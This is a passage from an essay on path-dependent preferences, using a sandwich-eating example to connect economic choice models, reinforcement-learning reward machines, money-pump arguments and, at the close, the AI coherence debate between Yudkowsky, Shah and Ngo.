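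Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, derive a model of such behaviour from axioms about choice. In one version, for finitely many options, the person scores each option on several criteria. If she has nothing yet, she picks the option with the highest total score. If she already has something, she picks the option with the highest total among those at least as good as what she has on every criterion. The axioms for this version are equivalent to those in Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), but simpler.

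The criteria work like Wentworth's committee members, but in the economists' model their total also determines which topping the pizza agent would choose if it had neither. When a commenter asked about this case, Wentworth replied that the agent's preferences don't determine the choice. If we use John's and David's utilities as the criteria, mushroom totals 3 and anchovy totals 4, so they would choose anchovy if they had no pizza yet. If they already had mushroom, they would keep it, because anchovy is worse for John.

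To apply the model to sandwiches, we need to decide what counts as the status quo. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) suggest that when someone makes a series of choices, her last choice is a plausible reference point. If the last sandwich is the status quo, the model fits the creature of habit but not the sandwich eater. One of Masatlioglu and Ok's axioms implies that if she would leave peanut butter for jam, she must also be willing to stay with jam when she already has it. She isn't, because having just eaten a sandwich makes her less inclined to choose it again. In these models, having an option can only count in its favour.

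## How much of the past has to be remembered

Whether a preference is path-dependent depends on how the state is described. If the description includes only that a person is at the table with one peanut butter sandwich and one jam sandwich on offer, then what she wants depends on what she ate before. Adding that she has just eaten peanut butter removes this dependence, because the description then determines that she wants jam.

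A reward can depend on the past under one definition of the state but not under another. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet had it. If the state includes only current requests and deliveries, this reward is non-Markovian, meaning that the present state and action don't determine it. Adding whether someone is still waiting for coffee to the state would make the reward Markovian. So it is more useful to ask how much of the past the state must contain than whether a preference depends on the past.

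### Four tastes and the memory they need

Consider four people who each want jam under one condition and peanut butter otherwise:

| She wants jam if | What she has to remember | Number of different memories |
|---|---|---|
| Her last sandwich was P | Whether it was P | 2 |
| Her last three sandwiches were all P | How many P she has just eaten in a row, up to three | 4 |
| She has eaten an odd number of P | Whether the number is odd | 2 |
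| She has eaten more P than J | How far one is ahead of the other | No limit |

A memory must determine what she wants now, and together with her next sandwich it must determine her next memory. The last taste requires so much memory because of the second requirement. To know what she wants now, she needs to know only whether she has eaten more peanut butter sandwiches than jam ones. But one jam sandwich cancels a peanut butter lead of one and not a lead of two, so her memory must distinguish them. It must distinguish any two different leads, because enough jam sandwiches will cancel the smaller one first.

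A taste that depends on the last three sandwiches could need as many as 15 memories, one for each of the eight possible triples and one for each of the seven shorter histories. The taste in the table needs only four because most of these differences don't affect what she wants. For example, after JPJ, PJJ or JJJ, she needs three more peanut butter sandwiches before she wants jam.

A taste can depend on lunches from long ago and still need very little memory. The odd-number taste needs only two memories, but a record of any fixed number of recent lunches is not enough for it. After one peanut butter sandwich and a thousand jam sandwiches she wants jam, and after one peanut butter sandwich and a thousand and one jam sandwiches she wants peanut butter. Her last thousand lunches are the same in both cases.

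If the number of lunches is fixed, even the person with the last taste, who counts her sandwiches, needs only a limited number of memories. Over thirty lunches, she never needs more than 16. She needs that many after the fifteenth lunch, when there are 16 possible leads and enough lunches left for the difference between any two leads to affect what she wants at one of them. Just before the thirtieth lunch she needs only two memories, because only whether peanut butter is ahead still matters.

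If she always gets what she wants, she may not need to count. She starts with peanut butter, then wants jam because she has had less of it. The jam makes the counts equal, and she goes on alternating. Someone who remembers only the last sandwich and also starts with peanut butter eats the same lunches. An observer can tell them apart only if someone else chooses some of their lunches. For example, after two peanut butter sandwiches and then a jam one, the person who counts wants jam, while the other wants peanut butter.

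### Haskell's smallest memory

In these examples we guessed what each person has to remember and then checked it. Haskell derives the memory from the preferences themselves. In his model, a person consumes some amount between zero and a maximum in each of a fixed number of periods, while chance changes an outside state, such as whether the economy is booming. Two histories of the same length are equivalent if they meet three conditions:

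1. The outside state is now the same.
2. Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one history as after the other.
3. If the same consumption and the same new outside state follow both histories, the longer histories are equivalent too.

Haskell merges equivalent histories, and each merged group becomes one memory.

The third condition is also needed. Suppose today's lunch is worth 1 less after history A than after history B, and tomorrow's lunch is worth 1 more. Every plan for the two days then has the same total value after either history. But when only tomorrow's lunch remains, it is worth more after A than after B, so a single memory for both histories would give the wrong value.

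We can apply the same procedure to the sandwiches by hand, although only as an analogy, since Haskell's consumption is a number in an interval and not a choice between two foods. As before, peanut butter is worth 3, jam is worth 2 and repeating the last sandwich costs 2. After two lunches there are four histories:

| History | Value of P next | Value of J next |
|---|---|---|
| PP | 1 | 2 |
| JP | 1 | 2 |
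| PJ | 3 | 0 |
| JJ | 3 | 0 |

The next sandwich has the same value after PP as after JP. If we add the same sandwich to both histories, they still end alike, so every later sandwich has the same value too. We can therefore merge PP with JP and, for the same reason, PJ with JJ. The two remaining groups have to stay separate, because a peanut butter sandwich is worth 1 after a history ending in P and 3 after one ending in J. Merging histories in this way gives us the memory variable "the last sandwich", which we didn't have to assume at the start.

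A small change in her tastes would change how much she has to remember. If a sandwich's value also fell by 0.5 when it matched the one before last, peanut butter would be worth 0.5 after PP and 1 after JP, and all four histories would stay separate. If repeats didn't lower a sandwich's value, all four would merge and she would need no memory.

Haskell proves that this memory is the smallest one that works. Any other memory that gives the same utilities and that she can update from one period to the next must distinguish every pair of histories that his does. A complete diary of her lunches would also work, but it would distinguish PP from JP unnecessarily. Under some continuity conditions, planning with the smallest memory is as good as planning with the diary.

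That result also requires the memory to determine which options are available. Suppose the larder holds only two jam sandwiches and nobody restocks it. After PJ she has one jam sandwich left and after JJ she has none, although her tastes are the same in both cases. To plan her lunches, she has to remember what is left in the larder as well as which sandwich she ate last.

Even when the least that must be remembered is a single number, that number may have to distinguish many histories. In one of Haskell's habit models, the new habit stock can be the average of the old stock and today's consumption. Eating 4 units and then 3 leaves the same stock as eating 2 and then 4, so these histories merge. But if someone can eat only 0 or 1 unit a day, each of the eight possible three-day histories leaves a different stock, and so does each of the more than one billion thirty-day histories. If her utility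 responds to every difference in the stock, no two of these histories merge.

A memory can also affect choices by changing beliefs rather than tastes. Haskell gives conditions for separating the two effects, and an example where they remain combined. In the example, a person's anxiety rises after a disaster, which makes her assign a higher probability to another disaster and also directly lowers her utility. Her behaviour may not reveal which effect caused it. Similarly, someone who avoids jam after a bad jar may expect the next jar to be bad, or she may have stopped liking jam.

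### When only proportions matter

Dolgopolov and colleagues use axioms to specify which differences between histories a person ignores. Under independence of self-concatenation, repeating a whole history any number of times doesn't change how good an option is after it, so jam is as good after PJ as after PJPJ. Under independence of permutations, the order of past choices doesn't matter, so jam is as good after PJJ as after JPJ.

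They prove that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when the value of an option depends only on the share of the person's past choices that went to each option. For example, half the sandwiches in both PJ and JPPJ are peanut butter. Repeating PJ gives PJPJ, and reordering that gives JPPJ. By the axioms, neither step changes any option's value, so every option has the same value after PJ as after JPPJ.

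The sandwich eater who remembers only her last sandwich satisfies the first axiom, because repeating a history doesn't change how it ends. She violates the second, because she wants peanut butter after PJ and jam after JP. The four tastes from the earlier table cover every combination of the two axioms:

| She wants jam if | Same wish after repeating the history? | Same wish after reordering it? |
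|---|---|---|
| Her last sandwich was P | Yes | No |
| Her last three sandwiches were all P | No | No |
| She has eaten an odd number of P | No | Yes |
| She has eaten more P than J | Yes | Yes |

The last of these tastes is the only one that depends on proportions alone and the only one that needs unlimited memory. She has to remember how many lunches she has had as well as the proportion, because she can't update the proportion without that number. For example, peanut butter makes up half of both PJ and PJPJ, but one more peanut butter sandwich raises its share to 2/3 in the first and 3/5 in the second.

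Preferences that depend on the proportions of past sandwiches also can't depend on only the last few. Suppose only the last sandwich matters. Then PJ is equivalent to J, and JP is equivalent to P. If order doesn't matter either, PJ is equivalent to JP, so having eaten jam is equivalent to having eaten peanut butter and the past has no effect. The same argument works if only the last K sandwiches matter, for any K, because we can repeat PJ K times and then move either all the peanut butter or all the jam to the end. Dolgopolov and colleagues conclude that a person who satisfies their independence axioms and remembers only a fixed number of choices has preferences that don't depend on history.

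Someone who cares about proportions can still fit the original sandwich example. Dolgopolov and colleagues derive the formula

v(a, h) = (1 − φ(a | h)) × u(a)

where φ(a | h) is the share of history h that consisted of option a, and u(a) is the option's intrinsic value. With u(P) = 3 and u(J) = 2, a second peanut butter sandwich after P is worth 0 and jam is worth 2, while after J, peanut butter is worth 3 and more jam is worth 0. She therefore wants a change after either sandwich. She differs from the person who remembers only the last sandwich after two lunches, because after both PJ and JP she values peanut butter at 1.5 and jam at 1. She wants peanut butter whenever it makes up less than 60% of her past lunches, so if she always gets what she wants, its share settles near 60%.

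The formula depends on several further axioms, including one called consistency. Suppose peanut butter after one history is at least as good as jam after another of the same length. Consistency requires this to remain true once she has added peanut butter to the first history and jam to the second. The formula satisfies consistency because, after ℓ lunches, another helping of any food multiplies that food's value by ℓ/(ℓ + 1).

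We can't tell from the original example whether she cares about the proportions of jam and peanut butter sandwiches she has eaten or about the last sandwich, because it covers only histories of one sandwich. Evidence on appetite suggests that order matters. Rolls found that the drop in liking was greatest within minutes of eating, which is hard to explain if a sandwich from last month counts as much as one from today.

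### Three axioms about what a person can ignore

A state with enough memory simplifies a utility function over whole sequences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, study a person or program that moves from state to state and has preferences over gambles on whole sequences of moves. They add one of three axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each is stronger than the one above it in this table:

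| Axiom | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The way someone reached a state doesn't affect how she ranks what could follow | Reward for the next step + multiplier × utility of the rest |
| Additivity | It doesn't affect her ranking even when what follows is only one branch of a larger gamble | Reward for the next step + utility of the rest |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | Value of the last state − value of the first |

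The sandwich eater violates memorylessness if the state omits her last sandwich, because her ranking of jam and peanut butter depends on which she ate last. If the state includes her last sandwich, she satisfies both memorylessness and additivity, because the utility of a sequence is then a sum of one reward per lunch.

The multiplier allows for preferences that are memoryless but not additive. Suppose another woman doesn't mind repeats and values peanut butter at 3 and jam at 2, but each peanut butter sandwich dulls her palate and halves the value of everything she eats afterwards. Halving the value of all later meals doesn't change how she ranks them, so her preferences are memoryless. Now suppose she can choose between two coin flips. The first gives her PJ on heads and nothing on tails, and the second gives her P on heads and J on tails. If her preferences were additive, both flips would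 be worth ½ × (3 + 2) = 2.5. But the peanut butter halves the value of the jam in PJ, so PJ is worth 3 + 1 = 4. The first flip is therefore worth only 2, and she prefers the second.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say path-obliviousness suits activities where only the result counts, such as chess or freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics or diving, where the performance matters. The sandwich eater's preferences violate it. PJP and PPP both start before she has eaten anything and end with peanut butter as her last sandwich, but PJP is worth 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 and PPP is worth 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The difference in value between the same two states would have to be both 8 and 5, which is impossible.

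Even this failure depends on what the state records. If the state also recorded her total enjoyment so far, PJP and PPP would end in different states. Each state's value could then be that total, and she would satisfy path-obliviousness. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly suggest putting more of the past into the state when preferences aren't memoryless.

### Machines that keep track of the past

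Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards by trial and error, face the same problem when they want a reward to depend on earlier events. The standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on the present state and action. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued that this assumption is often inappropriate. They described rewards in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened earlier or later. Their algorithm then builds an equivalent problem whose states contain enough history for the standard methods to work.

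A more recent tool is the reward machine. It has a finite number of internal states, and each event moves it from one state to another and produces a reward. For the sandwich eater, two states are enough once she has had her first lunch:

| Machine's state | She eats | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last was P | P | 1 | Last was P |
| Last was P | J | 2 | Last was J |
| Last was J | P | 3 | Last was P |
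| Last was J | J | 0 | Last was J |

A third state, for when she has eaten nothing, gives 3 for peanut butter and 2 for jam. If we only wanted to predict her choices, we could merge it with "last was J", since she takes peanut butter in both cases. But the rewards differ, because a first jam sandwich is worth 2 and a repeated one is worth 0.

As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, a program can learn what to do for each pair of an environment state and a machine state. The reward depends on history if we look only at the environment, but the pair removes that dependence. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that an ordinary reward machine gives a fixed number for each transition, so it can't represent rewards that vary by chance, such as the value of ore of varying purity. A stochastic reward machine instead attaches a probability distribution to each transition.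 The sandwich eater would need one if the quality of the jam varied unpredictably.

A more basic limit is that a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep count indefinitely, as Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) note in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. Suppose a machine with 100 states represents someone who wants jam whenever she has eaten more peanut butter sandwiches than jam ones, and peanut butter otherwise. There are 101 histories in which she has eaten from 0 to 100 peanut butter sandwiches and no jam ones, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state. Suppose these are the histories with 40 and 70 sandwiches. If she then eats 40 jam sandwiches, the machine again ends up in the same state in both cases. But in the first case she has eaten equal numbers and wants peanut butter, while in the second she has eaten 30 more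 peanut butter sandwiches than jam ones and wants jam. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer histories. Donnelly and colleagues overcome this limit with a specification language that has its own memory.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. For the person who counts her sandwiches, the stack can hold one letter for each surplus sandwich. When peanut butter is ahead, each peanut butter sandwich adds a P and each jam sandwich removes one. When jam is ahead, each jam sandwich adds a J and each peanut butter sandwich removes one. She wants jam exactly when there is a P on top.

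An alternative is to add counters. With two or more counters, a machine can carry out any computation, so it can represent more rewards than a machine with one stack. But a program may have to learn a separate response for every combination of counter values, which slows learning. Learning can be just as slow if the program has to respond to the full contents of a stack. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of a maze in which a program must find a treasure and then retrace its route to the exit. A stack that stores ten moves in four possible directions can have more than a million different contents.

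Varricchione and colleagues make learning easier by letting the program see only the top few symbols of the stack. In the maze, the top symbol is enough, because it shows the most recent move that the program still has to reverse. The program then has only five cases to learn, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. In general, hiding the rest of the stack does not worsen the program's choices if situations with the same visible symbols always have the same value and the same best actions. The person who counts meets this condition if she cares only about her next sandwich. To plan several lunches ahead, she may need to see further down, since one jam sandwich can cancel a surplus of one P but not a surplus of ten.

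## Whether someone with these preferences can be drained of money

The sandwich eater would pay a little for jam after peanut butter, and a little for peanut butter after jam, so it seems a trader could sell her the same two sandwiches back and forth until she ran out of money. Philosophers call someone in that position a money pump, and use the possibility of becoming one to argue that some preferences are irrational.

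### Three contracts on a dean's desk

Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets the standard case in a dean's office in 1955. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, which pays much more. You would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, you would rather be a full professor than an associate. The dean charges $20 for each change:

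1. You swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship.
2. You swap that for the associate professorship.
3. You swap that for the full professorship.

You now have your original offer and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond credits the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In his version, the person is always willing to pay more than some fixed amount ε for each change, so n rounds of three changes at ε each cost her 3nε. Hammond doubts that this proves much, because the person may pay less as she gets poorer. If her payments shrink fast enough, their total stays finite however long she trades.

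Gustafsson's argument needs only one round, because he isn't trying to show that she will go bankrupt. He holds that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. If certain preferences would force someone to do this in even one possible situation, he considers them irrational in every situation, even if she never meets such a dean.

### The holder and the eater

Two women each keep paying a cent for the other kind of sandwich. The first, the holder, has an uneaten sandwich and always wants the kind she isn't holding. She pays a cent to swap peanut butter for jam, then another to swap back, and ends up with the sandwich she started with and two cents less.

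The second, the eater, has one sandwich a day. Her canteen gives her the same kind as the day before unless she pays a cent to change. As before, peanut butter is worth 3 to her, jam is worth 2, and repeating a kind lowers its value by 2. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility. If she starts with peanut butter and pays to change at each of the next 29 lunches, her thirty lunches are worth 15 × 3 + 15 × 2 = 75. If she never pays, they are worth 3 + 29 × 1 = 32. By paying 29 cents in total, she gets lunches worth $43 more to her.

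| | Holder | Eater |
|---|---|---|
| Between payments | Eats nothing | Eats a sandwich |
| If she accepts every offer | P, less two cents | PJPJ…, less 29 cents |
| If she refuses every offer | P | PPPP… |
| Which result she prefers | Refusing | Accepting |

Both women alternate and pay every time. The eater even returns to an earlier memory, because the last sandwich she ate was peanut butter after both the first and third lunches. But the holder's second trade undoes her first because both involve the same sandwich, while the eater's trades are for different lunches. When the eater pays for peanut butter on Wednesday, she has already eaten the jam sandwich she paid for on Tuesday, so no trade can undo that lunch.

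No series of trades can drain the eater of money as long as she judges every offer by the same utility function over sequences of lunches. She accepts a trade only if it raises the value of her whole sequence of lunches, past and planned, minus what she pays. A series of trades that left her with the same lunches and less money would lower this total, so she must refuse at least one of them.

The holder doesn't have a preference cycle either. A cycle needs at least three options, and her preference between two changes with what she is holding.

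### Whether the cycle is to blame

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, argues that a preference cycle does no harm by itself. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and these states include everything she cares about. However many times she goes from A to B to C and back to A, she can't end up worse off, because she is in exactly the same state as before.

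If she cares about money, the states have to include how much she has. If she starts from "A with $10" and pays a dollar for each change, she ends in "A with $7", a different and worse state. If she could then get the $3 back for nothing, she would be where she started and the cycle would again be harmless. The money pump therefore depends both on her preferences and on the fact that money doesn't reappear by itself.

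Draining her of money also depends on her not planning. If she looks three trades ahead, she can see that she will end up with $7 and wish she had not traded. Nostalgebraist points out that a person who always takes the most attractive next step also does badly when her preferences contain no cycle. Suppose she likes C best, then A, then B, and can get from A to C only through B. She will stay at A because moving to B looks like a loss. The planner who ate jam first, to save peanut butter for the meal that counted double, had to accept a less attractive first step like this one.

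Nostalgebraist admits not knowing where a planner with cyclic preferences should stop. Every state is worse than some other, so she may have nothing to aim at. This seems a better objection to cyclic preferences than the loss of money, and it doesn't apply to the sandwich eater, who can rank her possible months of lunches.

Planning also gives the holder some protection. A commenter on the essay imagines a waiter who offers a customer with cyclic tastes a known number of chances to change his pizza for $1 each. The customer refuses every offer but the last. The holder can likewise plan ahead, paying one cent for the kind she wants at the start instead of paying for every swap.

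The commenter's next waiter rolls a die after each offer and makes another only if it lands on six, so the customer never knows which offer is the last. If a trader makes offers to the holder this way and she expects to accept any later ones, accepting the present offer raises her chance of ending up with the kind she now wants from 1/7 to 6/7. She accepts if that increase is worth a cent to her, and the trader then has a 1/6 chance to sell her original sandwich back to her.

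### Preferences over whole histories

Several commenters replied that nostalgebraist was wrong about what people have preferences over. One argued that, strictly speaking, people have preferences over complete histories of the world, including its past and future. Someone who happily pays to go from A to B to C and back to A forever may like that history, and her preferences among histories needn't contain a cycle.

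Nostalgebraist was unconvinced, because on this view the money-pump arguments, which many people take seriously, would make no sense. Nobody ever chooses between two complete descriptions of the rest of their life, and a theory about such choices seems to rule out very little. The next section discusses this last complaint.

The commenter answered that we can group together histories that differ only in details the person doesn't care about. Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. He isn't a money pump, because he gets to wear the colour he wants. Now suppose that for weekdays he also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow. If he has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, a trader can swap it for a yellow ticket, then a green one, and then charge him $1 to get the red one back. All three trades are about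 what he wears on the same day, so he has paid $1 and will still wear red.

The same test works for sandwiches. The eater has a peanut butter sandwich on Monday and a voucher for another on Tuesday. She pays a cent to exchange the voucher for a jam one. If the trader then offers to reverse the exchange for another cent, she refuses, because she has eaten nothing since and still wants jam on Tuesday. The holder accepts the offer if she treats vouchers as she treats sandwiches.

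Another commenter used a voucher example to show the limits of planning. Suppose a person with cyclic preferences has a voucher for A but prefers B. Someone offers her B in exchange for the voucher and a little cash, and she doesn't know what offers will follow. If her preference for B guides her choices at all, she should presumably accept, and a series of such unexpected offers could still drain her of money. Gustafsson instead assumes that the person knows every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality.

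### Pumping someone who looks ahead

Someone who foresees the later trades can avoid the standard money pump. Suppose the dean charges only for the last of the three trades, and you know this. You would pay to move from associate to full professor in the third trade, so if you accept the second, you will end up a full professor with less money. You prefer being an assistant professor to that, so you take the first trade, refuse the second and pay nothing.

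Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. With the dean's contracts, his "Upfront Money Pump" goes like this:

1. The dean offers to leave you alone with your full professorship for $20.
2. If you refuse, he offers you the associate professorship instead, for free.
3. If you refuse that too, he offers you the assistant professorship, also for free.

You would accept the third offer, because you prefer being an assistant professor to being a full professor. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to the assistant professorship, and you prefer the associate professorship, so you would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate professorship. If you would pay $20 to be a full professor rather than an associate professor, you pay the dean at the first offer, even though you could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three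 offers.

Your payment ends the negotiations, so the argument doesn't have to assume that you would keep choosing rationally after making a mistake. Gustafsson blames the cyclic preferences that stop you from refusing all three offers. He doesn't criticise the payment itself, which is sensible given what you would do later.

The argument relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree is a diagram of someone's successive choices and what each leads to. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on what the person can still reach from there. At the third offer, it doesn't matter that they turned down the first two or that they meant to turn down all three.

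The principle allows the sandwich eater to remember her last sandwich, which she needs to do to choose her lunch. After peanut butter, the sequences she can still reach are PJ and PP, and both contain the sandwich she has eaten. She may not give weight to JP, which she could have had if she had started differently, or to a plan she made at breakfast merely because she made it, but she doesn't need to do either.

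A person with cyclic preferences could try to keep her money by being resolute, like McClennen's chooser, and refusing all three offers because that was her plan. Gustafsson considers six versions of this defence and rejects them all. If she sticks to the plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, she acts against her preference. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she keeps her money only by giving up the cycle, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to show she should do. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she has used an option that isn't in the decision tree.

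His reply is less convincing when the person cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. Her outcomes would then include facts such as "I stuck to my plan", and she could refuse every offer without acting against her preferences. Gustafsson says that a past decision gives her no reason to act now, and that the lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Many people mind being exploited, and the money pump alone doesn't show that they shouldn't.

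Hammond gives a more practical reason to ignore the branches left behind. He describes an agent with incomplete preferences, like those of a veto committee, who can avoid a bad result only by remembering an option she has passed up. But if that option matters, she may also have passed up a better one before the tree began, and then the tree doesn't fully describe her problem. In principle, she might have to review her whole life before every decision. This makes it hard to consider forgone options, but someone could still keep track of one morning's offers.

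### Writing the past into the consequences

Hammond's own argument for consistent preferences needs no trader. His 1988 paper, as Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes it, begins from the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that people should value acts by their consequences. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond traces the approach to an earlier paper of his from 1977 and gives three postulates:

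- A person's behaviour is defined at every decision in every finite tree whose consequences come from a given set.
- She behaves the same way in the remaining part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole problem.
- The consequences she ends up with depend only on which consequences are available, and not on the shape of the tree.

Hammond calls the second postulate "dynamic consistency", but that term usually means that later choices agree with earlier plans, which is a much stronger condition. Even Hammond's naive addict satisfies the second postulate. The third postulate is the important one. In 1988 Hammond extended the argument to trees with chance events and uncertainty, and showed that anyone who satisfies the postulates must have complete and transitive preferences that obey the independence axiom. If her behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, she maximises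 expected utility.

Whether the sandwich eater complies depends on what we count as a consequence. If the consequences are just P and J, she doesn't comply, because she picks J after P and P after J even though both are available each time. She does comply if the consequences are sequences. With PJ and JP worth 5, PP worth 4 and JJ worth 2, she ends up with PJ or JP whether she chooses one meal at a time or picks a whole sequence from a list. After peanut butter, only PJ and PP are available, and she would choose PJ from that pair in any decision tree.

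The woman with the packed lunch has preferences that are inconsistent over time, even when each consequence is a whole sequence of meals. At breakfast she would choose peanut butter for both meals from a list of sequences, but after eating the first peanut butter sandwich she wants jam. If she has to choose one meal at a time, she ends up with peanut butter then jam if she is naive and doesn't foresee this change, or jam then peanut butter if she is sophisticated and does.

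A trader can take money from her as well. Suppose she is naive and has packed one sandwich of each kind. At breakfast she pays a cent to swap the jam sandwich for a second peanut butter one. After eating the first peanut butter sandwich, she pays another cent to swap the second back for jam. She has paid two cents to eat the lunch she packed, and the trader can do it again tomorrow. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the second swap and refuses the first. But she would pay her colleague a cent to promise not to swap with her, so that she eats PP, which she could have had for free by declining to swap. This closely resembles the dean's first offer, but Gustafsson's argument doesn't cover her because he assumes that preferences stay fixed throughout.

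In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond restates his theory in terms of mistakes people could have foreseen. He takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. The naive woman makes a similar mistake with her two cents, at least by her breakfast ranking. The eater has no such reason to regret her 29 cents. Hammond distinguishes these mistakes from the feeling of regret, which other theorists treat as part of the consequence.

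A trader therefore can't exploit someone just because she wants jam after peanut butter and peanut butter after jam. She is vulnerable only if something else is wrong, such as a breakfast plan that she will predictably pay to undo. Paying for every change isn't evidence of a problem, since people also pay for every meal.

The holder's case is harder to settle because it depends on whether she values the swaps themselves. If she cares only about what she eats and how much money she has, she has wasted two cents. But if she enjoys swapping, and each swap is worth more than a cent to her, she has paid less for the swaps than they are worth to her. Once we include the swaps in the consequences, neither Gustafsson's principle nor Hammond's postulates count against her. The trades look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which description is right. Gustafsson would ask whether it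 is rational to care about swapping for its own sake. We can't answer that by counting the money she spends, because it is a question about what people may reasonably want.

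## Whether a utility function over histories rules anything out

A utility function over whole sequences of meals can represent the sandwich eater, but it can equally well represent someone who picks her lunches in a way that makes no sense. Critics conclude that saying a person maximises such a function tells us nothing about her. They are right if all we know is what she chooses at each meal.

### A utility function for any behaviour

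Suppose a woman takes peanut butter when the next decimal digit of π is even and jam when it is odd. The first four decimal digits are 1, 4, 1 and 5, so she eats JPJJ. Her rule specifies what she takes after every possible history, so we can define a utility function for her by giving each sequence one point for every choice that follows the rule.

JPJJ scores 4, and every other sequence scores less. Following the rule is still best for her after the rule has been broken. If a friend makes her start with peanut butter, she loses the first point, but each remaining lunch adds 1 if she follows the rule and 0 if she doesn't. The same is true of any rule after any history, because past points can't change and only the rule's choice earns the next one. For an endless series of lunches, we can make the successive points worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keeps the total finite.

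A function that gave every sequence the same number would also fit whatever she did, but it would fit the opposite choices equally well. The points make her actual choice strictly better than the alternative at every meal.

### Counting the rules

Over four lunches there are 15 points at which she might have to choose: one before the first lunch, two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth. She can take either sandwich at each point, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible rules. Every one of them maximises some sequence utility. The number falls quickly if we limit what her choice may depend on:

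| Her choice may depend on | Situations she can tell apart | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Her last sandwich | 3 | 8 |
| Which meal it is | 4 | 16 |
| Her last sandwich and which meal it is | 7 | 128 |
| How many of each kind she has eaten | 10 | 1,024 |
| The whole history | 15 | 32,768 |

The 2 rules in the first row come from a fixed ranking of P and J. A separable sequence utility allows the 16 rules in the third row, because its ranking of P and J can differ between meals but can't depend on what was eaten earlier.

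Suppose a person's choice depends only on her last sandwich, and in the same way at every meal. Her rule specifies what she chooses when she has eaten nothing, after peanut butter and after jam. There are 8 such rules, and in 2 of them she always switches sandwiches. If her response can vary from meal to meal, there are 128 rules. People who plan ahead need this larger set because the number of meals left can affect what they choose now.

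The assumption that she maximises a utility function over histories therefore excludes none of the 32,768 rules. If we also assume that she responds only to her last sandwich, and in the same way each time, only 8 rules remain. This restriction on memory excludes more rules as the number of lunches grows. Over thirty lunches, there are more than a billion points at which she might have to choose, but still only 8 rules that satisfy the restriction.

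### What would refute the last-sandwich model

Four lunches can be enough to refute the strictest version of the model. The 8 rules produce only 6 of the 16 possible sequences: PPPP, PJPJ, PJJJ, JJJJ, JPJP and JPPP. If she eats PPJP, none of the rules fits, because she chose peanut butter after her first peanut butter sandwich and jam after her second.

If her response can vary from meal to meal, the model allows all 16 sequences, so we can't refute it by watching her choose freely for one week. We would have to choose some of her lunches for her. For example, we could give her PP one week and JP another, and let her pick the third lunch both times. Both histories end in peanut butter, so the model implies that she will make the same choice after each. If she reliably takes jam after PP and peanut butter after JP, the model is wrong about her. One mismatch wouldn't prove much, since she could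 be almost indifferent or have made a mistake. The test also assumes that her tastes are otherwise the same in both weeks.

A defender of the model could then add the sandwich before last to her memory. This repair is reasonable if the new model predicts choices that nobody has yet observed. But if the defender adds more memory after every failure, the model will eventually include the whole history, and no choice could then refute it.

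### Travelling in circles

This objection became prominent in a debate about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, because optimisation will have removed any inconsistency people could predict. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. Richard Ngo largely agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

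*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends Shah's point to every object in the universe. Even a stone perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The comment accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

Ngo first points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences at a single moment, among mutually exclusive outcomes. The axioms do rule out cyclic preferences at that moment. If the sandwich eater says on Sunday that she prefers PP to PJ, PJ to JP, and JP to PP, no sequence utility can represent her preferences. But Yudkowsky's argument is about behaviour over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence, and Ngo considers two.

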